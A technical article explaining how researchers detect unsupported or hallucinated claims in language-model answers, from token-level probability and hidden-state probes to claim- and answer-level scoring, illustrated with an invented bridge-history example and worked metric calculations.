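# Detecting unsupported claims that span sentences and whole answers in AI-generated text

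## What counts as an unsupported claim

People use large language models to answer questions, summarise documents and compile research reports with citations, and the text reads fluently whether or not it is right. Researchers call output that is false or not supported by the available evidence a "hallucination", and finding it automatically "hallucination detection". The many test sets, or benchmarks, for this task differ in what they require a detector to find. Belikova and Rykov (2026) surveyed them in *Mycelium* and found that scores from different benchmarks are often not comparable, partly because the benchmarks differ in which piece of text is judged and what evidence it is judged against.

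A claim is unsupported if the chosen evidence contradicts it or does not address it. Detecting unsupported claims therefore requires deciding how much text makes up a claim and which evidence counts.

An invented example helps with both decisions. Suppose someone asks a language model about the history of a bridge and gets this answer:

> The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931. Ruth Adler designed it. In April 1968 a flood damaged its east pier. The bridge therefore closed that June. Bridges of this type cannot withstand floods.

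The bridge, the people and the archive record are fictional. According to the record, the bridge opened in 1932. Tomas Reid designed it and Adler inspected it. The flood damaged the pier, but workers repaired it in May. The bridge closed in June because a tunnel replaced it.

### The units of checking

The smallest unit is the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Language models read and write text one token at a time. A model might write "1931" as one token, or as "19" followed by "31". An entity is a named or countable item in the text, such as a person, place, date, quantity or citation. "Ruth Adler" and "April 1968" are entities. A span is any unbroken stretch of tokens, whether it names an entity or, like "designed it", names nothing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that marks entities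 in long answers. The median span it marked was five tokens long.

A claim is a statement that evidence can support or contradict, and one sentence can contain several. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, splits "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit" into three claims, because the density, the number of residents and the quality of transit could each be right or wrong. Claims like these are called atomic claims because each states a single fact, which a checker can judge separately. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, counted 4,956 atomic claims in 500 long answers, about ten per answer.

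A claim can also span more than one sentence. A reader of the Harlow answer concludes that flood damage closed the bridge, but no single sentence states this. One sentence mentions the flood, and the next contains the "therefore" that links it to the closure.

The largest unit is the answer, meaning everything the model wrote in response to one question. A single verdict on the answer is enough to decide whether to show or withhold it, but not to find the error or judge how much of the text it affects.

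People disagree about where an error begins and ends, which makes it hard to annotate errors as spans, even though spans seem precise enough to be useful and long enough to mean something. Belikova and Rykov looked at 6,280 pairs of differing annotations of the same answers, and in 22.3% of the pairs one person's marks lay inside the other's. For example, three annotators who find the same error in "Ruth Adler designed it" might mark it differently, with one underlining the name, another the verb and a third the whole sentence.

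### Truth, source support and citation support

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If a clerk had mistyped the opening year in the Harlow record, an answer that repeated the mistake would be supported by the record but false. If the bridge was green and the record doesn't mention paint, an answer that mentions the green paint would be true but unsupported. Belikova and Rykov include this distinction in their definitions by classifying a claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to some body of evidence, which may be a supplied document, a set of retrieved pages or general knowledge at a given time.

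Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a simple test for source support. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to this source, ..." followed by the statement. The listener can make inferences. In their example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month his first solo album appeared (November 1968). It doesn't give his age, but a listener can work it out, so the source supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. The bare reply "He was 25 years old" can't be judged on its own, because nobody can tell who "he" is or which year is meant. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the source itself is right, and treat its quality as a separate measurement.

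How much inference to allow is a judgement call. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has separate labels for sentences that a document supports explicitly, those it supports only by implication, those that need outside knowledge, and fabrications.

Perez's study shows the benefit of judging a claim's source separately from its correctness. Perez gave language models a short data summary, or "brief", about the surroundings of a point on a map, then labelled each claim in their answers for both where it came from and whether it was right. In an invented passage about central Paris, "over 90 restaurants" misreads the brief, which lists 79. A mention of three metro stations is also wrong by the benchmark's rules, because the brief contains no transport data and nothing else backs the number. A mention of the Marais, the district where the point lies, is correct even though it is absent from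 the brief. A single true-or-false label would group the restaurant and metro errors together, although a model would need to read the data more carefully to avoid the first and invent less to avoid the second. The labels are not always easy to apply, and a human annotator and a language model following the same guide agreed on 85% of 2,203 claims.

Citation support is narrower than source support because the cited document itself must back the statement, regardless of what other pages contain. For example, a corrected sentence giving 1932 as the opening year may be true and supported by the record, but its citation fails if it links to a history of the tunnel that never mentions the opening. It can also be unclear which statement a citation covers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) discusses an answer with a reference mark directly after the word "tallest". A checker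 has to use the rest of the sentence to work out that the cited claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes two simpler citation failures, a source that does not exist and a real source that does not contain the cited content. The second is the bigger problem with current models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then fetched the pages the reports cited. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the cited facts only 39% to 77% of the time. Links from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 always worked, and the pages were relevant 94% of the time but supported the cited facts only 48% of the time.

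Some of that shortfall may come from the method. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, and their automatic judge counted uncertain cases as failures. On an earlier benchmark, DRBench, citation accuracy ranged from 78% (OpenAI's Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search). The exact rate is therefore debatable, but a link that opens on a relevant page is clearly weak evidence that the page supports the sentence beside it.

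### Four errors in the Harlow Bridge answer

The opening year is wrong by one. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) classify errors in machine-written summaries and call a wrong time or place a circumstance error. Here the error is confined to one entity, so a checker needs only the first sentence and the record.

In the example, Ruth Adler is real and did work on the bridge, so the false part of "Ruth Adler designed it" is the relation between them. Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026), in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, describe this as relation-level hallucination, in which a summary keeps the entities of its source but gets the connections between them wrong. Comparing lists of names will not reveal this error, so the checker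 has to read the full sentence and enough of the previous one to know what "it" refers to.

Even the type of error is debatable here. In the typology of Pagnoni and colleagues, it could be an entity error, with "Adler" in place of "Reid", or a relation error, with "designed" in place of "inspected". Either correction gives a true sentence. Their annotators had similar difficulty, agreeing only moderately on the category when all three agreed that a sentence was wrong.

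The flood and the closure both happened, but the "therefore" between them is false. A checker that takes one sentence at a time can pass both, since the flood did damage the pier in April and the bridge did close in June. To catch the error, it has to take the two sentences together and compare them with the recorded reason for the closure. Pagnoni and colleagues call this a discourse link error, and they showed their annotators each sentence within the whole summary so that the annotators could see such errors. One of their two collections consisted of single-sentence summaries and contained no discourse errors.

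False causal links are also hard to spot for a checker that has all the text. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, sorts errors into eight types, one of which is presenting unrelated events as cause and effect. Errors of cause and of time order tended to be the hardest for models to detect, while wrong numbers and wrong events were the easiest. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors and 36% of the time-order errors. Many of the benchmark's errors were planted deliberately, so these percentages are better evidence of relative difficulty than of how often a model would catch natural errors.

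The last sentence generalises from one bridge in one flood to every bridge of a kind. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of generalisation in 4,900 model-written summaries of scientific texts. They checked whether summaries dropped the limits on a conclusion, for example by turning a result about a stated share of patients into a present-tense statement about patients in general. Three of the ten models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model-written summaries as in summaries by human experts. The models date from early 2025 or before, and summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. Peters and Chin-Yee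 compared the summaries with the original texts and did not judge whether the broader statements were true, so their figures concern whether the source supports a claim.

Peters and Chin-Yee also point out that a statement like "children like sweets" leaves open whether it means some, most or all children. The Harlow conclusion is ambiguous in the same way. If it means all bridges of this type, the record contradicts it, because a flood hit this bridge in April and workers had repaired it by May. If it means most of them, the record does not settle the matter, so the conclusion is unsupported on either reading. A reader needs the whole answer to see this, because the earlier sentences establish what "this type" means and contain the only evidence for the conclusion.

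### Measuring a detector

A detector can miss errors, and it can flag text that is fine. Suppose one checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 70 out of 160, or 44%. The false positive rate is the share of supported claims that the detector wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

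$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.4375 \times 0.70}{0.4375 + 0.70} \approx 0.54$$

F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low. Flagging all 1,000 claims would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 10%, for an F1 of 0.18.

Accuracy would be misleading here. The detector in the table classifies 880 of 1,000 claims correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would classify 900 correctly. Real data are similarly imbalanced. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) combined six sets of human-annotated answers and found that about 10.8% of the words were in hallucinated spans. They chose F1 so that the correct majority would not dominate the score.

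Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only 30 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, would flag 21 of them along with 97 supported claims, and its precision would fall to 18%. In the collections that Huang and Lane combined, the share of hallucinated words ranges from 3% to almost 47%, so precision on one collection poorly predicts precision on another.

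Most detectors score each item, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. AUC evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random error scores above a random correct item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct items score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

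A detector with a high AUC can still miss many hallucinations. The best detector that Obeso and colleagues built for Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.90 on long answers, but at a 10% false positive rate it missed 28% of the hallucinated entities.

All these numbers depend on the unit being scored. Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark the errors in each answer. Its F1 was 0.50 when they counted tokens and 0.69 when they counted sentences, where a sentence is wrong if it overlaps a marked span. The Harlow answer shows how such a gap can arise. If the annotator underlines "Ruth Adler" and the detector underlines "designed", the detector matches none of the annotator's tokens but still flags the right sentence.

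## How token-level detectors score an answer

A token-level detector scores each token in an answer by how likely it is to be part of an error. The simplest detectors base the score on probabilities that the language model already computes as it generates the answer.

### Probability and entropy

To write the next token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The Harlow Bridge opened in 19" the model gives "31" a probability of 0.4, "32" 0.3, "28" 0.2 and "35" 0.1, and picks "31". The low probability of its own choice is a possible warning sign. Obeso and colleagues express it as perplexity:

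$$\text{PPL}_i = \exp\big(-\log p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})\big) = \frac{1}{p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})}$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $q$ is the question and $t_{<i}$ is everything the model wrote before $t_i$. The perplexity of "31" is 1/0.4, or 2.5. It would be 1 if the model had given "31" a probability of 1.

Entropy takes the alternatives into account too, and measures how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary $V$:

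$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid q, t_{<i}) \log p(v \mid q, t_{<i})$$

In the example, the entropy is about 1.28. If the model had given "31" a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy would be about 0.17.

Neither number separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. After "The Harlow Bridge opened", a model might split its probability between "in 1931" and "to traffic in 1931", which raises the entropy even though both continuations give the same year.

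Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers to the same question, group the ones that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers mean the same if each entails the other. Long answers need an adaptation, because they contain many facts and no two samples will match as a whole. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before the entity they wanted to score, had the model write ten short continuations from there, and used GPT-4.1 to decide which of them were equivalent. The score is

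$$H^{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{c \in C} p(c) \log p(c)$$

where $C$ is the set of groups and $p(c)$ is the share of the continuations in group $c$. If six continuations give 1931 as the opening year, three give 1932 and one gives 1928, the semantic entropy is about 0.90. If all ten give 1931, it is 0.

A low score therefore means consensus among the samples (*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, 2026), and the samples can agree on a wrong answer. A model whose training data repeated the wrong year, 1931, may produce it in all ten samples. All three signals share this weakness. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, argues that detectors relying on a single signal per token fail exactly when the model is confidently wrong. Semantic entropy is also slow because it needs ten extra pieces of text for every entity.

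### A probe on the hidden states

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden state contains information about the token and the text before it, some of which may never show up in the probability of the next token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers.

The probe of Obeso and colleagues reads the hidden state about 95% of the way through the stack, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. It computes

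$$p_i = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + b\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight for each number in the hidden state. The probe multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the products and adds a learned constant $b$. This part is the linear head. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, so a sum of 2 becomes 0.88 and a sum of −3 becomes 0.05. The result, $p_i$, is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity.

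CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had already used this formula in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) to find where summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions depart from a supplied source. Their probes worked well on the kind of task they were trained on and poorly on the others. Obeso and colleagues applied the same idea to answers written without a source, and checked the entities against known facts.

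A linear head can read the hidden states but cannot change them. In a stronger version of the probe, Obeso and colleagues also inserted LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, into the layers below the head. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts the adapters together with the head, so that the hidden states separate errors from correct text more clearly.

The catch is that the model also uses those hidden states to write. With unrestrained adapters, Llama-3.1-8B won only 35.9% of comparisons with its original self on a test of answer quality, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a second term to the training loss limits the damage:

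$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the win rate was 52.8% and the MMLU score was 71.2%, while the AUC for detecting errors dropped only from 0.894 to 0.890. Most of the published LoRA results used a different and much weaker constraint, under which the 8B model's win rate was 34.4%. The small drop in AUC suggests that a version usable in practice would detect errors almost as well.

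### From entity labels to token scores

The probe learns from answers in which another language model, using web search, marked each entity as supported or not. Every token in an unsupported entity gets the label 1. Tokens in supported entities and all tokens outside entities get 0.

These labels are too coarse for single tokens. If the model writes "1931" as "19" and "31", the first token would be just as right in 1932, the year in the record. Training the probe to give "19" a high score would teach it something false. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

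$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = (1 - \omega) \sum_{i \in T} w_i\, \text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s \in S} \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the penalty for a score $p$ given a label $y$. It equals $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when the label is 0, so it grows as the score moves away from the label. The first sum runs over all tokens $T$. Its weight $w_i$ is 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary tokens are so numerous that they would otherwise dominate the sum. The second sum runs over the entities $S$ and uses only the highest token score in each.

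Say the probe gives "19" a score of 0.1 and "31" a score of 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum includes a penalty of 2.30 for "19" and 0.11 for "31". The second sum includes only the 0.11 penalty, because one high score is enough to flag the year. Had 1931 been correct, the same scores would have produced a penalty of 2.30 in the second sum, since one high score is also enough for a false alarm. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mostly from the tokens that reveal the error.

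The finished detector applies the same maximum rule:

$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{i \in s} p_i$$

The entity "1931" gets a score of 0.9. Obeso and colleagues scored entities by their highest perplexity and highest entropy in the same way, so the methods can be compared.

### How well the probe works

The test answers came from two sets of prompts that ask for long, detailed factual answers. LongFact has 2,280 prompts, and Obeso and colleagues wrote about ten times as many for LongFact++, including biographies, court cases and requests for references. Five open models answered them: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. The probes for the two Llama models were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, and those for the other three on 2,000 each.

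For Llama-3.3-70B, the methods reached these AUCs on LongFact and on three other sets of questions:

| | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH (worked solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
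| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The difference is larger in recall. At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact, the LoRA probe misses 28% of the hallucinated entities, the linear probe misses 35%, and semantic entropy, the best of the simple signals, misses 61%. The LoRA probes for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on the same prompts, so the result does not depend on one family of models. All these figures measure agreement with automatic labels, which contain mistakes.

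The simple signals do much better on short answers, and for Llama-3.1-8B plain entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92). But the TriviaQA test is easy, because it leaves out every question that the model got right on some of its five tries and wrong on others.

Short answers are also much cheaper to label, but a probe can't learn everything it needs from them. In tests with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, those trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind on long answers, however many examples they had. Probes trained on long answers lost under 0.05 on short ones. What a probe learns from long text mostly carries over to short text, but long text also contains something a probe doesn't learn from trivia answers.

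The MATH result is the most surprising, because none of the training data were mathematical and a worked solution has no entities to score. Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens and checked whether wrong solutions scored higher than right ones. They suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. However, they judged solutions only by their final answers, so a high AUC does not show that the probe's highest score falls on the faulty step. For the 8B model, semantic entropy (0.85) also did slightly better than the linear probe on MATH.

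A more flexible classifier may extract more information from the same hidden states. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear head with a small neural network and raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact answers by Qwen2.5-7B. Their linear probe already scored well above the 0.84 that Obeso and colleagues report for that model, so the two set-ups must differ. The gain of 0.05 is therefore more informative than the final AUC of 0.95.

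### Scoring while the model writes

The main practical advantage of a probe is that it uses hidden states that already exist. Applying the linear head takes one multiplication and sum per token, needs no search or second model, and gives a score as soon as the token appears. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) timed a related detector that reads hidden states during writing and gives one score per answer, and found that it added a median of 0.5% to the response time. A method that also sampled four more answers and compared their meanings took 7 to 34 times as long on short questions.

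Fujikawa and Sato also found that a detector for long answers should read more than one position. They counted a LongFact++ answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported. Probes that read the hidden state at a fixed position, such as the last token, had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.65. Their detector, which keeps the highest value of each learned feature across all tokens, had an AUC of 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.74 for Llama-3.3-70B.

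Scoring tokens as the model writes them makes it possible to stop an answer before the user sees it. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, by replacing the answer with "I don't know" whenever their probe scored a token above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, and right answers fell from about 21 to 10. They consider this trade-off impractical.

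The system in *Features as Rewards* (2026) lets the answer continue instead of stopping it, and intervenes in the text when a probe score exceeds 0.7, up to 30 times per answer. A false alarm then causes an unnecessary intervention, which is less harmful than losing the whole answer.

### Reading an answer through a second model

A probe needs a model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models do not provide. A detector can instead feed the finished answer to a second, open model and probe that one.

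Obeso and colleagues tested whether probes work on other models' text by swapping answers among their five models. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model read its own answers, so most of the signal does not depend on which model wrote the text. Probes on larger models did better, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge. A small model may lack the knowledge to recognise that a larger model's obscure statement is true.

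For answers based on supplied documents, the second model can read the documents too. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) have an "observer" model read the source passages, the question and the answer in one pass, without generating text. They average its hidden states over the answer's tokens, and a linear classifier turns the average into a single probability that the answer contains something unsupported. They use a middle layer because the last layer did clearly worse. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported spans, four observers reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89. Prompting the same observers to say whether the answer was supported gave at most 0.73, though with only one, untuned prompt. Reading an answer took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, depending on the observer's size.

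One such probe covered answers from six models, including GPT-4. Leaving a model out of the training data lowered the AUC by at most about 0.02, but all six models date from 2023. The combined AUC is also higher because some of the models make far more errors than others, so a detector can gain by recognising text from the weaker models. The best observer's AUC, computed for each model separately and then averaged, was 0.86. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, where about one answer in ten had an error, its F1 at the default threshold was only 0.40.

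This kind of probe does not locate the error. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) kept the token scores and trained small language models to mark the faulty tokens in other models' finished solutions to maths problems. Their targets include logical flaws and wrong intermediate results, which are not entities. On incorrect solutions to one set of problems, their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached a token F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model more than fifty times its size. A detector with 8 billion parameters scored about the same on the incorrect solutions but wrongly flagged 1.3% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 5.2% for the smallest detector.

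These detectors depend heavily on their training data. They were trained on solutions from GPT-4o-mini, and the larger detector's F1 fell to 0.41 on maths solutions from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its F1 was 0.49 on one set of programming problems. Retraining with added code and Gemini solutions raised the programming score to 0.74 but left the Gemini maths score almost unchanged at 0.42.

Other work uses the order of the tokens. Itkin's detector, which needs no hidden states, describes each token by 33 numbers, including text statistics, the results of an entailment check and the token's improbability under a language model. A neural network then processes these numbers along the answer in both directions. The detector reached an AUC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, 11 points more than a classifier that looked at each token alone. Most of the gain came from the order, because strong evidence at one token can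 determine the score of an ambiguous neighbour in the same span.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the exact token where an error starts. In one comparison, the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model were slightly better than Mistral-7B's own for locating the starts of errors in Mistral's text. The test contained only 57 such starts, the result comes from a single training run, and two of the simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's own states. The result is therefore only a tentative reason to doubt that a model's own hidden states are always the best for locating errors in its text.

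A second model that waits for the finished answer is slower than the probe and cannot interrupt the answer, but it can assess the whole text. Rathmayr and colleagues used the highest score from a token-level detector as the answer's score, then averaged it with the score from their observer. This raised the AUC from 0.86 for the token-level detector alone to 0.92. On summaries, the observer alone reached 0.84, against 0.75 for the token-level detector. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a token-level detector for answers based on retrieved documents, also uses the highest token score for the whole answer. This rule held up well against detectors built to judge whole answers, but some of those detectors performed well enough to suggest that judging an answer may require information that no single token score contains.

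## Why token scores miss claims that extend over many tokens

A token-level detector is well suited to catching the wrong opening year in the Harlow answer, because the whole error is in "1931". The errors about who designed the bridge, why it closed, and what its flood implies about similar bridges take up more text. Token scores can miss these longer errors for four reasons. Each token may be fine by itself, the text that completes the false claim may come later, pooling the scores may hide the error, and a score may reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the claim.

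### False relations between correct words

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M^3*, represent a statement as

$$p = \langle r;\ e_1, \dots, e_k;\ a \rangle$$

where $r$ is a relation, $e_1$ to $e_k$ are the entities it connects, and $a$ stands for attributes such as dates and quantities. A relation-level error keeps the entities and changes $r$ or $a$. Without attributes, the Harlow answer contains ⟨designed; Adler, bridge⟩, while the record contains ⟨designed; Reid, bridge⟩ and ⟨inspected; Adler, bridge⟩. Each part of the false statement also occurs in a true one, so a detector that looks for support word by word can find some for every word.

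Real answers contain the same kind of error. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about preparing for an ultrasound. The source passage recommends 3D scans between weeks 20 and 32 and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model's answer recommended "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The source mentions both that interval and the best pictures, but doesn't link them. The annotation covers all eleven words because no shorter part is clearly the error.

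A detector that scores single tokens can miss unsupported claims even when it has the source text. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) describes a detector that hides one token of the answer at a time and tries to recover it from the source. If it finds no confident match, it flags the token. One of the researchers checked its verdicts on 700 words by hand. The detector wrongly flagged 74 of 588 supported words. It missed 12 of 71 words from passages with no basis in the source and 32 of 41 words from passages that contradict the source.

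The last group is small, but the gap is too large to ignore. One likely reason is that contradictions often reuse the source's words. If the detector hid "Adler" in the Harlow answer, it could recover the name from the record, where Adler appears as the inspector. The detector's training also skips words outside the verbs and their arguments, including some words that join statements, such as conjunctions.

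### Claims that are not yet complete

A hidden state reflects only the text up to its token, so a probe that scores tokens during writing cannot use later text. The sentence saying that a flood damaged the pier in April 1968 is true, so there is nothing to flag. At "therefore", the model has not yet written what the flood supposedly caused. The false claim that the flood caused a closure is complete only when the model writes "closed". A probe could give that token a high score, but it would already have scored the flood sentence and "therefore".

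How late the warning comes depends on word order. If the answer had reported the closure first and then added "because a flood had damaged its pier", the sentence would have been accurate up to the word "because". Similarly, in the overgeneralisation at the end of the answer, "Bridges of this type" makes no unsupported claim until "cannot withstand floods" follows.

Waiting for the finished answer has limited benefit if a second model then reads it from left to right, because each hidden state still depends only on the earlier text. To use later text as well, the detector needs a model that reads in both directions or a score computed from the whole answer.

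On RAGTruth, Itkin found that a network reading the answer forwards reached an AUC of 0.802, one reading it backwards reached 0.817, and one reading it in both directions reached 0.840. The comparison probably understates the value of later text, because some input features describe whole sentences and so gave even the forward network some information about later words. But most of the useful context lay within about ten words, so the result supports reading a little ahead and provides little evidence about errors that connect distant sentences.

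### One number for many tokens

To judge a claim from token scores, a detector has to combine them. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) gives the two usual rules for a text $y$ of $T$ tokens with scores $s_t$:

$$s_{\text{mean}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_{\text{max}}(y) = \max_t s_t$$

Another option is to treat each score as an independent probability of error and compute the chance that at least one token is wrong, $1 - \prod_t (1 - s_t)$. Here are the results for three invented claims of 20 tokens each:

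| | Maximum | Mean | At least one wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date: one token at 0.9, the rest at 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| False relation: every token at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Correct claim: every token at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum catches the wrong date but misses the false relation, and the mean misses both. Lowering the threshold for the mean to 0.15 would catch the false relation, but the wrong date would still pass, and every correct claim with an average above 0.15 would trigger a false alarm. Multiplying the probabilities flags everything, including the correct claim, because 20 small risks add up to a large one.

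Using only the tokens of one claim in the calculation removes some irrelevant scores. *LM-Polygraph*, a set of tools for measuring uncertainty, does this. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes multiplying the probabilities of the claim's tokens, or taking their mean or maximum entropy. But each of these methods ignores the order of the scores and the grammar that connects the words. When Itkin trained and tested the two-directional network on shuffled words, its AUC fell to 0.791.

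Researchers have not agreed on how to use token scores to flag even a single word. Obeso and colleagues flag an entity if any of its tokens has a high score, while Yamada and Arase flag a word only if all of its tokens look wrong. Under the second rule, a detector would miss the wrong year "1931" if it could match the "19" to the "1932" in the record.

Min and colleagues took maths problems that a model had answered incorrectly, generated ten new solutions to each, and used token scores to choose one. Choosing the solution with the lowest mean score gave the right answer 31.8% of the time. Comparing only the worst tenth of the tokens gave 34.3%, and comparing only the least suspicious token in each solution gave 35.2%. A majority vote gave 25.8%, and at least one of the ten solutions was right in 56.4% of cases. The success of the least suspicious token is surprising, because that token is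 unlikely to contain the error. It may mean that token scores partly reflect the quality of the whole solution, which would count in favour of token-level detectors.

*Token-Guard* (2026) describes a system that scores tokens and then longer segments while a model writes. Its analysis of five failures lists multi-step reasoning and combining material across a long text among the problems that token-level checking cannot handle. Five cases cannot show how common such failures are, but they suggest that scoring segments as well as tokens may still miss some errors.

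### Uncertainty about wording

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also identifies uncertainty about which claim to make next. After "The Harlow Bridge", for example, a model may assign similar probabilities to mentioning the opening and mentioning the designer.

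The paper proposes a score called claim-conditioned probability to isolate uncertainty about the fact. The method takes the most likely alternatives to a token and uses a language-inference model to test whether they contradict the chosen token. The score includes uncertainty between "1931" and "1932" because they contradict each other, but excludes uncertainty between "opened" and "entered service" because they do not.

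This works less well for a false link between two facts. Suppose the model gave similar probabilities to "The bridge therefore closed" and "The bridge later closed". Only the second is true, but the two don't contradict each other, because a closure caused by the flood would also have come after it. The method could therefore treat the model's uncertainty as a matter of wording and discard it, even though that uncertainty would have revealed the error.

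In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's phrasing varied among sampled answers with the same meaning. This variation correlated only weakly with whether the answer was right. The questions had short answers, and a long answer can express the same meaning in many more ways.

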